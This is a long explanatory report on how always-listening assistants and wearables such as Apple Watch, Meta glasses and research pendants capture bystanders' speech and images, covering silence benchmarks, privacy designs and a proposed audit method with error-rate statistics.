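People usually look at whoever they are talking to, and a camera can detect this. In the Selective Attention System, gaze and body position helped most when the sound was hardest to judge. They raised the F1 score by 0.03 with one person in a quiet room and by 0.14 with four people in a noisy one.

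A watch has no view of the wearer's face, but its accelerometer can detect a raised wrist. The Apple Watch has a setting that lets people lift the watch to their mouth and speak to Siri without a wake word. People also lift their wrists to check the time or drink coffee, so the gesture works best when combined with speech close to the microphone.

A gesture like this helps because the program has to judge only the speech that follows it. Suppose the wearer raises a wrist for all 8 requests in an hour, and only 12 of the other 92 segments follow the same movement. If those 12 are no harder to reject than the rest, a program that accepts 5 percent of other speech would make 0.6 false responses an hour instead of 4.6, and its precision would rise from 62 to 93 percent. These numbers are invented, and none of the papers above measured how often raising a wrist starts an assistant by mistake.

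Physical cues may add little when a program already has a transcript. *BEARING* (2026) tested whether models could identify whom a speaker was addressing in conversations between several people, and found that the transcript alone came within about one percentage point of every richer combination of video and sound direction. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) cites earlier research in which gaze helped, and *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* found that information about where the speaker was facing significantly changed models' responses to ambiguous remarks. The Selective Attention System has no transcript, which may explain why the camera helped it so much.

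A designer may have to choose between transcribing everyone nearby and filming them. Activating the assistant when the wearer raises their wrist avoids both, because an accelerometer records only the wearer's movements.

### Testing whether an assistant stays silent

Most tests of spoken-language models expect an answer to every item, so they don't penalize a model that always responds. Since 2025, researchers have published several benchmarks in which silence is sometimes the right response. Many test full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak and control when they start speaking.

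Some benchmarks include speech addressed to other people. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) has 100 such remarks, including one in which a user breaks off to reassure a grandmother. In ten recordings in the voice benchmark *InteractionBench* (2026), a user thinks aloud, and the assistant fails if it speaks before the user asks for help. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to stay silent while people talk to each other and to leave what they said out of its next answer. The second requirement matters for unintended capture because an assistant can keep quiet during a private conversation and still use it later.

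In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 2,000 conversations among three or four people and an assistant called Aria. In one version of each conversation, a speaker asks Aria for help by name, the nearest thing here to a wake word. In the other, only the context shows who should answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from a written transcript, responded 64.3 percentage points more often when the request included the name. Eight speech models working from the audio showed no statistically significant difference.

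Silence can also trigger these models. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) found in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* that a pause or a direct address prompted five families of models to speak far more reliably than a false statement or a danger did. A person who stops to think could therefore get an unwanted reply.

Other benchmarks test standing instructions, such as "tell me when the water boils", where the assistant should speak only when the event happens. *ProactiveAudioBench* (2026) contains 1,999 such instructions for recordings of speech, music and other sounds. In 975 of them, the event never occurs as specified, so the assistant should say nothing. The table shows some of the results. The first two models received the sound in one-second pieces and could reply after each one. The other three received it through their own live interfaces.

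| Model | Correct, timely notifications | Spoke when it should have stayed silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 45.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus Realtime | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 7.7% | 23.0% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 4.5% | 6.1% |

StepAudio 3 Realtime had the lowest false alarm rate, at 6.1 percent, but missed almost everything it should have reported. Even that rate is high for a device that listens all day. The recordings average about a minute, so it corresponds to nearly four false alarms an hour, although many of the recordings contain sounds chosen to be confusing.

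A model may announce an event even when it can correctly answer that the event hasn't happened, and better sound recognition wouldn't fix this kind of mistake. In a smaller experiment accompanying the benchmark, the model Seed 2.0 Lite had to say whether a sound had occurred a given number of times. In 11 of 12 cases where it had not, the model answered this question correctly but still gave a false notification when given the original instruction.

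Video assistants have the same difficulty. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from the voice test of the same name, used 812 videos. In 69 of its tasks, the event the model was asked to watch for never happened. JoyAI-VL, a system designed for live interaction, spoke during 89.9 percent of those tasks. In another task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to report when a light turned green. It reported all four times this happened but made 104 remarks, 95 of them repetitions.

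The benchmark also scores silence from 0 to 100, subtracting points for each unnecessary remark. Human volunteers scored 74.7, JoyAI-VL 29.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B 10.9. When Song and colleagues deleted replies at random, the silence score improved, but correct replies were lost too. Systems that let a model reason and use tools before each decision were much better at staying silent, but each decision took about half a minute, which is too slow for tasks such as watching a pot of water.

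## Watches, glasses and pendants that sense continuously

If a smart speaker saves part of a dinner conversation, it has usually activated by mistake. A watch designed to take notes all day may save the same conversation while working as intended. The watch's error is capturing people, places or moments that the wearer did not mean to include, rather than activating at the wrong time.

Apple's newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, have two features that capture speech. Live Rewind holds the last few seconds of sound and transcribes them when the wearer asks, and Siri Recap summarizes conversations throughout the day. Camera glasses such as Meta's can send live video to an assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at.

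### Fifteen seconds on request

Live Rewind lets an Apple Watch wearer read what somebody has just said, so the watch has to capture the words before the wearer asks for them. According to Apple's privacy paper, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, sound from the microphone flows into a buffer inside the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's chip that apps, the operating system and Apple can't read.

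The watch's buffer works like a smart speaker's, but it holds 15 seconds of sound instead of one or a few seconds. That is about 37 words at the pace of the dialogue in *The West Wing*.

When the wearer presses the crown twice, the watch sends the buffered audio to the Secure Exclave of the paired iPhone, as Lily Hay Newman reported for WIRED in September 2026. The phone transcribes the audio, deletes it and returns the text to the watch. If the phone is out of reach, the transfer fails and the watch deletes the audio. If the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers whose data Apple says nobody can read, including Apple itself.

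Apple also states that Live Rewind activates only when the wearer presses the crown. This is true of the transcription, but the buffer must already be running for there to be anything to transcribe.

An accidental double press is the closest equivalent here to an unintended activation. A deliberate press can also capture too much, because the transcript isn't limited to the sentence the wearer missed. A wearer who wants the name of a restaurant might also get a verbatim remark from the next table. The transcript doesn't identify speakers, so the wearer could easily attribute the remark to the wrong person.

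### Notes throughout the day

Siri Recap needs no request. Once the wearer has turned it on, it runs all day or on a schedule based on time or place. Apple and WIRED describe these steps:

1. A small AI model on the watch checks whether anybody nearby is speaking. It doesn't transcribe anything.
2. If the model detects a conversation, audio flows into the protected buffer. The watch encrypts the audio, sends it over Bluetooth to the iPhone's Secure Exclave and deletes its own copy.
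3. The phone decrypts and transcribes the audio, then condenses the transcript. Apple aims to cut it to less than half its length by removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone. The phone then deletes the audio.
4. A safety model on the phone screens the condensed text and removes potentially harmful terms.
5. The phone encrypts the text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute with some context, such as calendar data, what is playing, the city, and labels like "home" or "grocery store". It doesn't send the precise location.
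6. Apple's models on those servers write a title and a summary, which return to the phone and watch in encrypted form.

Ten minutes of talk at 148 words a minute is 1,480 words, so the condensed version could be about 700 words long. That is enough to preserve every topic and many details, even if the final summary is much shorter.

The summary then appears in the Siri app and can sync to the wearer's other devices through iCloud in a form Apple can't decrypt. Apple states that summaries are deleted automatically if the wearer takes no action, but also that the wearer "can" set them to delete after up to seven days, so the default is unclear. The wearer can also save a summary indefinitely.

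The small model in step 1 detects speech but doesn't determine who is taking part in the conversation. Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are to favor the wearer's conversations over those of passers-by. It also pauses while the wearer listens to media or takes a call through headphones paired to the phone or watch.

These signals are indirect. Apple's example is a lecture in a quiet room, which Siri Recap will summarize although the wearer may not speak. A stranger's long, clear phone call could produce much the same signals. Requiring the wearer's voice in each conversation would exclude the call, but also the lecture. Apple's support page doesn't mention such a requirement.

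### Apple's claim that no recording exists

Apple says nobody can share or hand over a recording from these features "because no recording exists". *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), by a practitioner who extracts data from Apple devices, explains that if the design works as Apple describes, somebody who copied everything on the phone would find text but no audio. Apple also invites outside experts to check its promises about Private Cloud Compute.

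The blogger Dr. Drang objects in *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) that a summary needs context, so the device must first keep some version of what people said. He considers a transcript a type of recording, even if the device deletes it after writing the summary. Apple's description partly supports him, because both audio and a transcript exist for a time, though where Apple says nobody can reach them.

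A summary can disclose an illness or a job offer without quoting anyone, so what it reveals matters more to the people speaking than whether it counts as a recording. Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, but a name said aloud may appear in the summary. Apple built the feature to leave out certain sensitive information, such as financial data and government identity numbers, but warns that the filter may miss some of it. The wearer can also export a summary to apps such as Notes. Apple promises that deleting the original removes it from the wearer's synced devices, but doesn't promise that this removes exported copies.

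The lack of a recording can even work against the person summarized. Apple warns that summaries may leave out, misunderstand or misreport important details. If a recap says a colleague agreed to a deadline when she had only agreed to think about it, she has no audio to help her correct it.

Deleting audio does not reassure everyone who wears a listening device. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that listens for words its user wants to stop saying, alerts the user and immediately discards the audio. Three of the 12 participants still worried that it might process sensitive speech, even though they had agreed to use it. Most people near a listening watch have not agreed to its use.

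The legal position is also uncertain. The technologist Lauren Weinstein points out that US states that require everyone's consent to a recording, such as California, usually regulate eavesdropping too. If a court decided that using a watch this way counted as eavesdropping, the wearer might have broken the law even without recording anything. Apple isn't initially offering either feature in the European Union, and neither is available in China or to users under 18. The age limit applies only to wearers, so an adult's watch can still summarize a child's conversation.

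### Two trials of the beta

Apple released the first test version with both features on 3 November 2026, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, written for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) described wearing a Series 12 throughout the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to run all day.

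The following Monday, Cox chatted with a barista in a café. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared on his watch and phone, including how the barista had bought a video game at a lower price. Cox then sat in a corner and typed his article, and the watch summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details.

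At other times, the watch summarized specifics from his partner's therapy session, and his partner reacted to the summary with "Oh Jesus". It also summarized parts of a phone call that his partner took in another room.

None of this was an unintended activation, because Cox had turned the feature on. His chat with the barista was the kind of conversation Apple built Siri Recap to summarize, although the barista didn't know about it. The other café conversations and the phone call are clearer failures to limit the feature to the wearer's conversations. One possible explanation is that Apple promises to prioritize those conversations, not to exclude all others, and Cox had no conversation of his own to prioritize while he sat typing in silence.

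A schedule that limited Siri Recap to working hours might not have helped much, because Cox was working in the café on a Monday afternoon. A "never at home" setting would protect a household better, but it can't distinguish a meeting from a private conversation at the next desk.

This was one reporter's trial of unfinished software on the broadest setting. It shows that these errors can happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require counting the conversations that the watch correctly ignored.

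After two weeks of testing, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) instead concluded that the privacy safeguards made the feature less useful. Both reviews could be right, because a summary can be too vague for a wearer who needs exact figures from a meeting and still reveal too much about a stranger.

The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Michael Tsai's collection of reactions *Audio Intelligence* (2026), defends Apple's decision to limit Siri Recap to the watch. If it worked on a phone alone, someone could hide the phone in a conference room and get summaries of meetings they hadn't attended. Requiring the watch to be unlocked and on its owner's wrist prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that the owner is part of the conversation, as the call in the other room showed.

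### Live assistance from a camera

A wearer might use live camera assistance to ask which bus is arriving or what is in a cupboard. The camera also captures anyone at the bus stop or in the kitchen, even though the question doesn't concern them. If the wearer forgets to end the session, the glasses can keep recording in far more private places. The footage of bathrooms and bedrooms that contractors reported seeing came from a live feature of this kind.

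Some designs record much less. The prototype in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable*, which hooks over the ear, waits for a wake word, then records the question and takes one photo if the question is about something visible. The wearer's phone does all the processing and usually answers in two to three seconds. The photo can still include a stranger, but it doesn't record their movements as continuous video would.

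Battery life also limited what this prototype could capture. Its battery holds 200 milliamp-hours, so to last a day it could draw an average of only about 8 milliamps:

200 / 24 ≈ 8.3

Waiting for the wake word drew 80 to 100 milliamps, which would empty the battery in about two hours. The designers therefore expected people to turn on listening for short periods, such as a half-hour walk. Larger batteries and more efficient chips will allow longer listening, so short battery life can't replace a deliberate restriction on capture.

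Meta is already testing prototype glasses that have no such restriction and record continuously, according to a Financial Times report cited by Pero (2026) in *Meta Is Toying With the Idea of Smart Glasses That Record Everything*. Meta has not announced them as a product.

### The October 2026 fault in Meta's glasses

In October 2026, owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses reported a more traditional error, in which the glasses saved audio and transcripts without anybody saying "Hey Meta". Most of what is known comes from one owner's Reddit posts about three pairs, from the second and third generations, that began doing this after a firmware update. The owner also said that a notification light inside the glasses sometimes came on during normal conversation.

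Several other owners reported similar activations, but Keverenge had not reproduced the fault. Meta replied that it had resolved the issue and that people could review and delete their voice logs. This implies that something was wrong but doesn't confirm the owner's details or explain the cause.

A single defective unit is unlikely to explain the same behavior on three pairs. But one person owned all three, so they aren't independent cases. A problem with that person's account or phone app could have affected every pair, though it would not easily explain the other owners' reports.

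TechSpot reported that before Meta announced the fix, its support staff advised the owner to turn off microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history, and disable both automatic updates and the feature that detects when someone is wearing the glasses. The owner complained that these steps would disable the glasses' main functions and leave the fault unexplained. If the fix came as an update, turning off automatic updates could also have delayed it.

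The owner found the problem because the recordings appeared in the app. A similar fault would be much harder to notice on glasses that recorded continuously, because an unexpected recording would look like all the others.

### Using one sensor to control another

A device can capture less if a less revealing sensor triggers a more revealing one. *EgoTrigger* (2025) describes glasses that use sound to trigger the camera, whose pictures can later help the wearer remember what happened. One version cut the number of frames by more than 54 percent.

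The main purpose was to save power, since streaming high-resolution video continuously would draw an estimated 770 milliwatts. The benefit to bystanders is less certain. Taking half as many pictures doesn't halve the number of people recorded, because someone who stands nearby for a minute may still appear in the remaining frames. The microphone also has to run continuously so that the camera can stay off.

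*AnomaSense* (2026) describes a wrist-worn device that runs a motion sensor all the time but keeps its microphone off until the sensor detects unusual movement. The microphone then turns on briefly to help identify what the wearer is doing. To test whether the system could work with only part of the sound, the researchers trained it to distinguish 20 activities and removed different amounts of each second of audio.

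| Sound kept from each second | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All of it | 96.89% |
| One unbroken half-second | 92.33% |
| One unbroken fifth of a second | 88.19% |
| One sample in five, across the whole second | 95.17% |
| One sample in ten, across the whole second | 94.27% |

Keeping scattered samples gives better accuracy than keeping one short stretch, but it may protect speech less. At 148 words a minute, a word takes about 0.4 seconds, so a stretch of a fifth of a second holds only about half a word. Keeping one sample in five leaves 8,820 samples a second, slightly more than the 8,000 of a traditional digital phone call. If those samples are evenly spaced, the speech could remain understandable while the microphone is open.

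The motion sensor also collects personal information, because the way people move can help identify them. *AnomaSense* excludes this risk from its scope. People nearby still benefit, because a motion sensor on someone else's wrist does not capture their speech.

### Hiding the faces of bystanders

Software can also remove people from images before an app receives them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on smart glasses and describes several such protections. One of the most developed is *BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023), a system that uses the wearer's eyes and voice to work out who the wearer is talking to.

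Earlier systems judged who the wearer was talking to mainly from the picture, and might pick somebody near the center or facing the camera. In a hospital, that could expose a visitor who was watching a nurse wearing the device treat somebody else. Corbett and colleagues instead used the wearer's attention, because people look often at a conversation partner and seldom stare at strangers.

Their system treats every new face as a bystander's. It records the share of time the wearer spends looking at the face, and the share spent looking at it while speaking. If either share passes a threshold, the system reclassifies the person as a subject, meaning somebody the wearer intends to interact with. Before releasing an image to an app, it masks the faces of all bystanders and of any subject the wearer isn't looking at.

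Finding faces in every frame would slow down the headset, so the system searches only every eighth frame. In between, it uses the headset's map of the room to track where each face should be. The system runs entirely on the headset and doesn't send unmasked images to another computer.

Sixteen people took part in the test, in 11 groups with one to three bystanders each. One person wore a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft augmented reality headset, and spent three minutes asking questions of a partner seated about two meters away. The two then swapped roles. Corbett and colleagues tried two pairs of thresholds.

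| Looking alone | Looking while speaking | Bystanders' faces masked | Subjects' faces left visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% | 99.32% | 93.63% |
| 25% | 15% | 98.14% | 96.27% |

As with a wake-word detector, a stricter threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The researchers chose the lower thresholds because these thresholds left the subject visible more often while masking only about one percentage point fewer of the bystanders' faces.

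The percentages count faces in individual frames, not people. The system ran at 52.6 frames a second, so a bystander who stays in view for a minute appears in about 3,160 frames. If masking fails in 1.86 percent of them, the face is visible in about 59 frames, or about 21 with the stricter thresholds. One clear frame may be enough to identify somebody, so masking 98 percent of faces may protect fewer than 98 percent of people.

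The system also needs to track the wearer's eyes, which not all camera glasses can do. It doesn't hide voices, and it can't tell whether a subject has agreed to appear. If a wearer stares at a stranger for long enough, the system treats the stranger as a subject. Corbett and colleagues mainly wanted to keep malicious apps from collecting bystanders' faces. A wearer's normal behavior is a reasonable guide for that purpose, but a poor one for protecting bystanders from the wearer.

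Bystanders may not feel protected even when masking works, because they get no sign that it is happening. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, bystanders wanted significantly more control over how their data is shared, and more say before recording, than wearers were willing to give. The researchers recommend automatic protection mainly for sensitive places, where they think it is worth taking some control away from the wearer.

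### Pendants that record only the wearer

Many makers of wearable recorders leave it to the wearer to protect other people. The recorder company Plaud tells its customers to obtain any consent the law requires, and Amazon makes Bee wearers responsible for data about minors, according to *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*. A wearer can follow such rules in a planned interview but can hardly do so in a crowded café. Apple presents its watch features as an alternative to gadgets that record whole conversations, according to Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*. However, Siri Recap also leaves the wearer to decide about consent.

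A device could avoid some of the problem by recording only its wearer. Pierce and Zulfikar's *MeMic* describes a prototype that does this without analyzing anybody's voice. Its microphone is off by default. A motion sensor against the skin detects the wearer's throat vibrations, and when they are strong enough, the device turns on the microphone and a light. Both turn off when the wearer stops talking.

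To separate speech from other movement, the device keeps only vibrations between 85 and 400 cycles a second, roughly the range of the human voice. About every 0.05 seconds it measures their strength, how quickly the strength is changing, and how often the signal crosses zero. The microphone turns on only if all three measurements pass their thresholds.

Twelve people tested a version that fit snugly around the neck. They read aloud, nodded, swayed, drank water and listened to 30 seconds of recorded speech. The researchers calculated the error rate by comparing the time the device got wrong with the time the wearer spent speaking:

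error rate = (false alarms + missed speech) / wearer's speaking time = 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09

For every 100 seconds that the wearer spoke, the microphone was wrongly on for about seven seconds and missed about two seconds of speech. These figures may not apply to a full day. If the wearer says little during a two-hour meeting, the sensor has far more time to make false alarms than it had in the short test, and dividing by so little speech would make the rate look much worse. The device also picks up anyone who talks at the same time as the wearer.

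A separate online study compared people's reactions to this design and to continuous recording. The 150 participants who passed attention checks had each watched one of two nearly identical videos. The narrator explained in one video that the pendant recorded only while its wearer spoke, and in the other that it recorded all the time. Participants rated statements from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement.

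| Statement | Records only the wearer's speech | Records continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the device raises privacy issues | 4.76 | 5.08 |
| Wearing it could be considered inappropriate | 3.79 | 4.39 |
| People would not be offended by it | 3.43 | 2.82 |

All three differences favor the device that records only its wearer, but the privacy difference is small and the least certain of the three. The questionnaire had 14 items, and with that many comparisons, a difference this small on one of them could easily be due to chance. Even for the speech-triggered version, the average participant clearly agreed that the device raised privacy issues.

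The participants also never saw the device make a mistake, because the actor in the video turned its light on and off with a hidden button. When they ranked several designs, they preferred a pendant with a light. But the researchers had measured accuracy only on the snug necklace, and a pendant that hangs loosely over clothing would pick up the throat's vibrations less reliably.

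## How to evaluate a continuously sensing assistant

A test of a watch, pendant or pair of glasses that senses all day has to establish what the device captured and from whom, where the data went, and whether people nearby could tell that the device was sensing. Counting unintended activations covers only part of this, because a watch can take notes on the wrong conversation without an unintended activation.

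Much of the method already exists. The 2020 audits showed how to detect and count a smart speaker's activations. ETSI's *Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (2026), a specification from a European standards organization, explains how to measure missed calls. In September 2026, the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, published an examination of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, described by PPC Land (2026). The examination covered the wake phrase, recording light, stored data and deletion. None of this work measures how much of other people's conversation a wearable captures, so that part of the protocol below is a new proposal.

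### One measure for each stage

In this table, "published" means an audit, experiment or standard has already used the measure. "Proposed" means the measure is new, or is an existing one applied to a new kind of device.

| Stage | Measure | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | Unintended activations per hour | Published: Dubois and colleagues, Schönherr and colleagues |
| Response | Unintended responses per hour | Published, as confirmed triggers: Schönherr and colleagues |
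| Capture | Minutes of unintended capture per day worn | Proposed |
| Selection | Share of captured speech from conversations the wearer was not in | Proposed |
| Upload | Seconds of unintended audio or video uploaded | Published for one Echo: Schönherr and colleagues. Proposed for wearables |
| Storage | What remains after deletion, and where | Partly published: PPC Land on the Hamburg examination. Repeated checks proposed |
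| Indicator | Truthfulness: share of captures during which the indicator is on | Published for speakers: Dubois and colleagues. Proposed for wearables |
| People nearby | Notice rate: share who realize that the device is capturing them | Published for laptop users. Proposed for wearables |
| Usefulness | False reject rate | Published: ETSI |

An evaluation has to report the false reject rate alongside all the other rates, because a device that never activates would otherwise get a perfect score for privacy. For a watch that takes notes, the equivalent is the share of the wearer's own conversations that it misses. Auditors should measure false accepts and false rejects with the same software and settings. Otherwise a manufacturer could report false accepts at a strict threshold and false rejects at a lenient one.

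The share of captured speech that comes from other people's conversations can mislead on its own, as can the share of a household's recordings that are unintended. If a watch captures 15 minutes of strangers' talk a day, that share falls when the wearer talks more, even though the strangers lose just as much privacy. Reporting minutes per day would show that the amount of strangers' speech captured hasn't changed.

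Auditors also need a rule for what counts as "unintended" that any two of them would apply the same way. The simplest rule is for the wearer to list, before each test, the people and objects the device should capture.

### Counting events

A detector can report a single phrase many times. In the October 2026 streaming test by Kim and colleagues, the detector produces a score every 0.1 seconds, so one phrase can score above the threshold a dozen times in a row. They count these as one event. A new event can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least 1.0 second has passed since the last detection.

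A genuine call counts as detected if an event occurs between the start of the wake phrase and 0.5 seconds after it ends. Kim and colleagues count false alarms on a separate recording that never contains the wake phrase, so every event in it is an error.

An outside auditor can adapt these rules without access to the detector's score. An event begins when a light, a sound, a log entry or a burst of outgoing data appears, and a new one can begin only after these signals have stopped for one second. Commercial devices may respond slowly, so the auditor should start by timing their responses to some genuine calls and widen the half-second limit if necessary.

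The number of activations counted depends on how long a gap must separate them. Dubois and colleagues treated bursts of network traffic within five seconds of each other as one activation. If a device lights up for two seconds, goes dark for two seconds and lights up again, that counts as one activation under their rule and two under the one-second rule. Auditors should publish the time of every event so that others can recount.

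An hourly rate also depends on how the hours are counted. Auditors should play new material once, count every event and divide the total by the playing time. They should use replays only to investigate particular triggers. For a wearable, they should report both the hours worn and the hours with audible speech, because a device has few chances to make errors on a quiet day.

### Scenes with a known right answer

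Unlike a reporter's weekend trial, scripted scenes can show how often a device captures the wrong conversation. Auditors stage these scenes with hired actors who agree to be recorded, in a closed room laid out as a café or home so that the device can't capture real strangers.

| Scene | What happens | What the device should keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Television | A drama plays while the wearer cooks in silence | Nothing |
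| Next table | Two actors talk two meters away, first while the wearer types and then while the wearer talks to a friend | Only the wearer's conversation |
| Another room | An actor takes a phone call behind an open door | Nothing |
| A guest declines | The wearer explains the device, the guest refuses, and the wearer pauses it | Nothing after the pause |
| Camera | The wearer asks about a bus timetable while an actor walks past and a letter lies in view | The timetable |
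| Control | The wearer has a conversation and makes several requests | The conversation and the requests |

The scenes should test whether a device follows the rules its manufacturer states. Apple says it designed Siri Recap to summarize the conversation "most audible to you". In some runs of the scene with strangers at the next table, the wearer's friend should speak softly and the strangers loudly, so that the loudest conversation is not the wearer's.

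The scene with the guest needs two versions. In the version above, the auditor checks whether the pause works, and whether the wearer can delete what the guest said before refusing and keep everything else. In the second version, the wearer ignores the refusal and leaves the device running, so the auditor can see whether the device itself reacts to the refusal or the guest has to rely on the wearer.

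A device can also pass a scene because the feature being tested is inactive. Apple sets daily usage limits for Live Rewind and Siri Recap, so a watch that has reached its limit might ignore everyone, including the strangers. Siri Recap also stops summarizing nearby conversations while noise cancellation is on in the wearer's AirPods. Auditors should run the control scene before and after each of the others to confirm that the device is still working.

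One run of each scene isn't enough. If a device leaks nothing in 20 runs, its true leak rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Sixty clean runs would lower that upper limit to just under 5 percent.

### Tracing speech with planted phrases

An auditor can trace where speech goes by having each actor mention an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as "Otterbridge library is closing its map room". The auditor uses a different fact for every speaker, scene and run, and later searches for all of them. If a summary mentions the map room, the auditor knows whose conversation it came from.

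The search should cover transcripts, summaries, notifications, exported notes, the account history and every synced device. The auditor should also ask the assistant what is happening at Otterbridge library, because it might use information it doesn't display.

A transcript may contain the exact words spoken, but a summary may keep only the fact, such as that a library is closing part of its collection. Two reviewers should therefore look for each fact as well as its wording, without knowing which scene it came from. Their checklist should include some facts that nobody mentioned, to measure how often they report a false match.

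Invented bank-card numbers can test whether Siri Recap filters out financial data. Apple says it designed the feature to omit such data, so a card number in a summary would mean that the filter had failed. A missing number wouldn't show that the watch had ignored the conversation, since the filter might have removed it.

Ordinary facts can go missing too, because Siri Recap shortens conversations heavily. The control scene helps to correct for this. Suppose the actors plant 50 facts in the wearer's own conversations and 30 of them reach the summaries, while 9 of the 50 planted at the next table do:

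estimated share captured = (9 / 50) / (30 / 50) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30

The watch certainly captured the parts of the strangers' talk that contained the 9 facts, 18 percent of those planted. If it captured all of the wearer's conversation and summarizes both conversations the same way, it captured about 30 percent of the strangers' talk. If it tends to drop faint voices when summarizing, the share is higher than 30 percent.

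### How many hours a test needs

Misfires are rare, so a short test can make a poor device look good. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to treat misfires as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour, the probability of n events in T hours is:

P(n) = e^(−λT) (λT)^n / n!

Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television twice to a Cortana speaker and recorded 54 distinct misactivations, or 0.40 per hour of material. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.53. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 54 or more misactivations, and if it were at the upper end, there would be the same chance of 54 or fewer. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the difference between Netflix shows and conversation in a home.

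The true rate of unintended activations can be above zero even if a test records none. If activations occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a test of length T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, the rate is therefore below about 3/T.

To show that a device misfires less than once a week, an auditor needs three weeks without a misfire, or 3 × 168 = 504 hours. If people wear the device for 14 hours a day, a week contains 98 hours of use, so the test takes 3 × 98 = 294 hours. The test must run longer if the device misfires.

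| Misfires during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one a day | Hours needed to show fewer than one a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72 | 504 |
| 1 | 114 | 797 |
| 2 | 151 | 1,058 |

The auditor has to choose the length of the test in advance, because someone who restarts it after each misfire will eventually get 504 hours without one from almost any device.

Even a good device can easily fail this test. One that misfires once a fortnight on average, half as often as the limit allows, has only a 22 percent chance of running for 504 hours without a misfire. A longer test that allows a few misfires is fairer to the manufacturer.

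ETSI requires testing with 24 hours of speech, such as news or talk radio. That is enough to expose a bad detector, since one that averages 0.40 false accepts an hour would produce about ten. But a device with none in 24 hours could still average up to three a day.

Missed calls need a different calculation because each call has only two outcomes. ETSI recommends at least 60 calls for each test condition and the Agresti-Coull method for the interval. If a device misses x of n calls, the 95 percent interval is:

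p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / m), where m = n + 3.84 and p = (x + 1.92) / m

A device that misses 3 calls out of 60 has a measured false reject rate of 5 percent, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 14 percent. If it misses 30 out of 600, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 3.5 to 7.1 percent. ETSI recommends 600 calls for the whole test, 60 from each of ten speakers.

### When misfires come in clusters

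Misfires often aren't independent. For example, a show with a character whose name resembles the wake word can cause several in one episode. An auditor learns less from several misfires with the same cause than from the same number with separate causes.

If the 54 Cortana events had come in 18 clusters of three, the rate would still be 0.40 an hour, but the auditor would have only 18 independent observations. The interval would widen from 0.30–0.53 to about 0.24–0.64. In general, if every cluster contains k events, the interval becomes about √k times as wide.

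Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no misfires. If misfires come in groups of three, 504 hours without a misfire show that there is less than one group a week, which could still mean nearly three misfires a week.

Wearables add another kind of clustering, because people differ in how much they talk, where they go and who sits near them. Ten people who each wear a watch for five days do not provide 50 independent days. One remedy is to draw ten wearers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate with all of their days. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval that reflects the differences between wearers. This interval will be rough with only ten people, so recruiting more wearers is usually better than following the same ones for longer.

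Testing several devices at once saves time. Six watches could complete 504 hours of testing in three and a half days of continuous playback. Each watch should hear different material, because watches that heard the same recordings would tend to react to the same phrases.

### Testing lights and deletion

To test whether an indicator accurately shows when a device is capturing data, an auditor films it while using each function in turn and compares the footage with what the device captured. Results should be reported separately for each function, because an average could hide a failure in one of them. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg investigators found that the light on Meta's second-generation glasses comes on for photos and videos but stays off while the wearer talks to the assistant about the surroundings.

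The auditor should also cover the light, both before and during a recording. In the Hamburg tests, some coverings blocked the light without triggering the safeguard that disables the camera. The glasses also checked for a covering only when a video started, so someone could cover the light a moment later and keep recording.

Measuring the notice rate requires participants who don't know what the test is about. They could do another task near a wearer, at several distances, indoors and in sunlight. Researchers would then question them, as in the laptop experiment by Portnoff and colleagues. Some sessions should involve no recording, to show how many people report a recording when there was none.

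The Hamburg investigators judged the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stood close and looked directly at the frame. *Smart glasses*, from France's data protection authority (CNIL), similarly describes the range of such lights as limited and notes that some uses have no light at all. Both sources assess how visible the lights are, but neither counts how many people noticed them. Inspectors know where to look, so passers-by probably notice the lights less often than these findings suggest.

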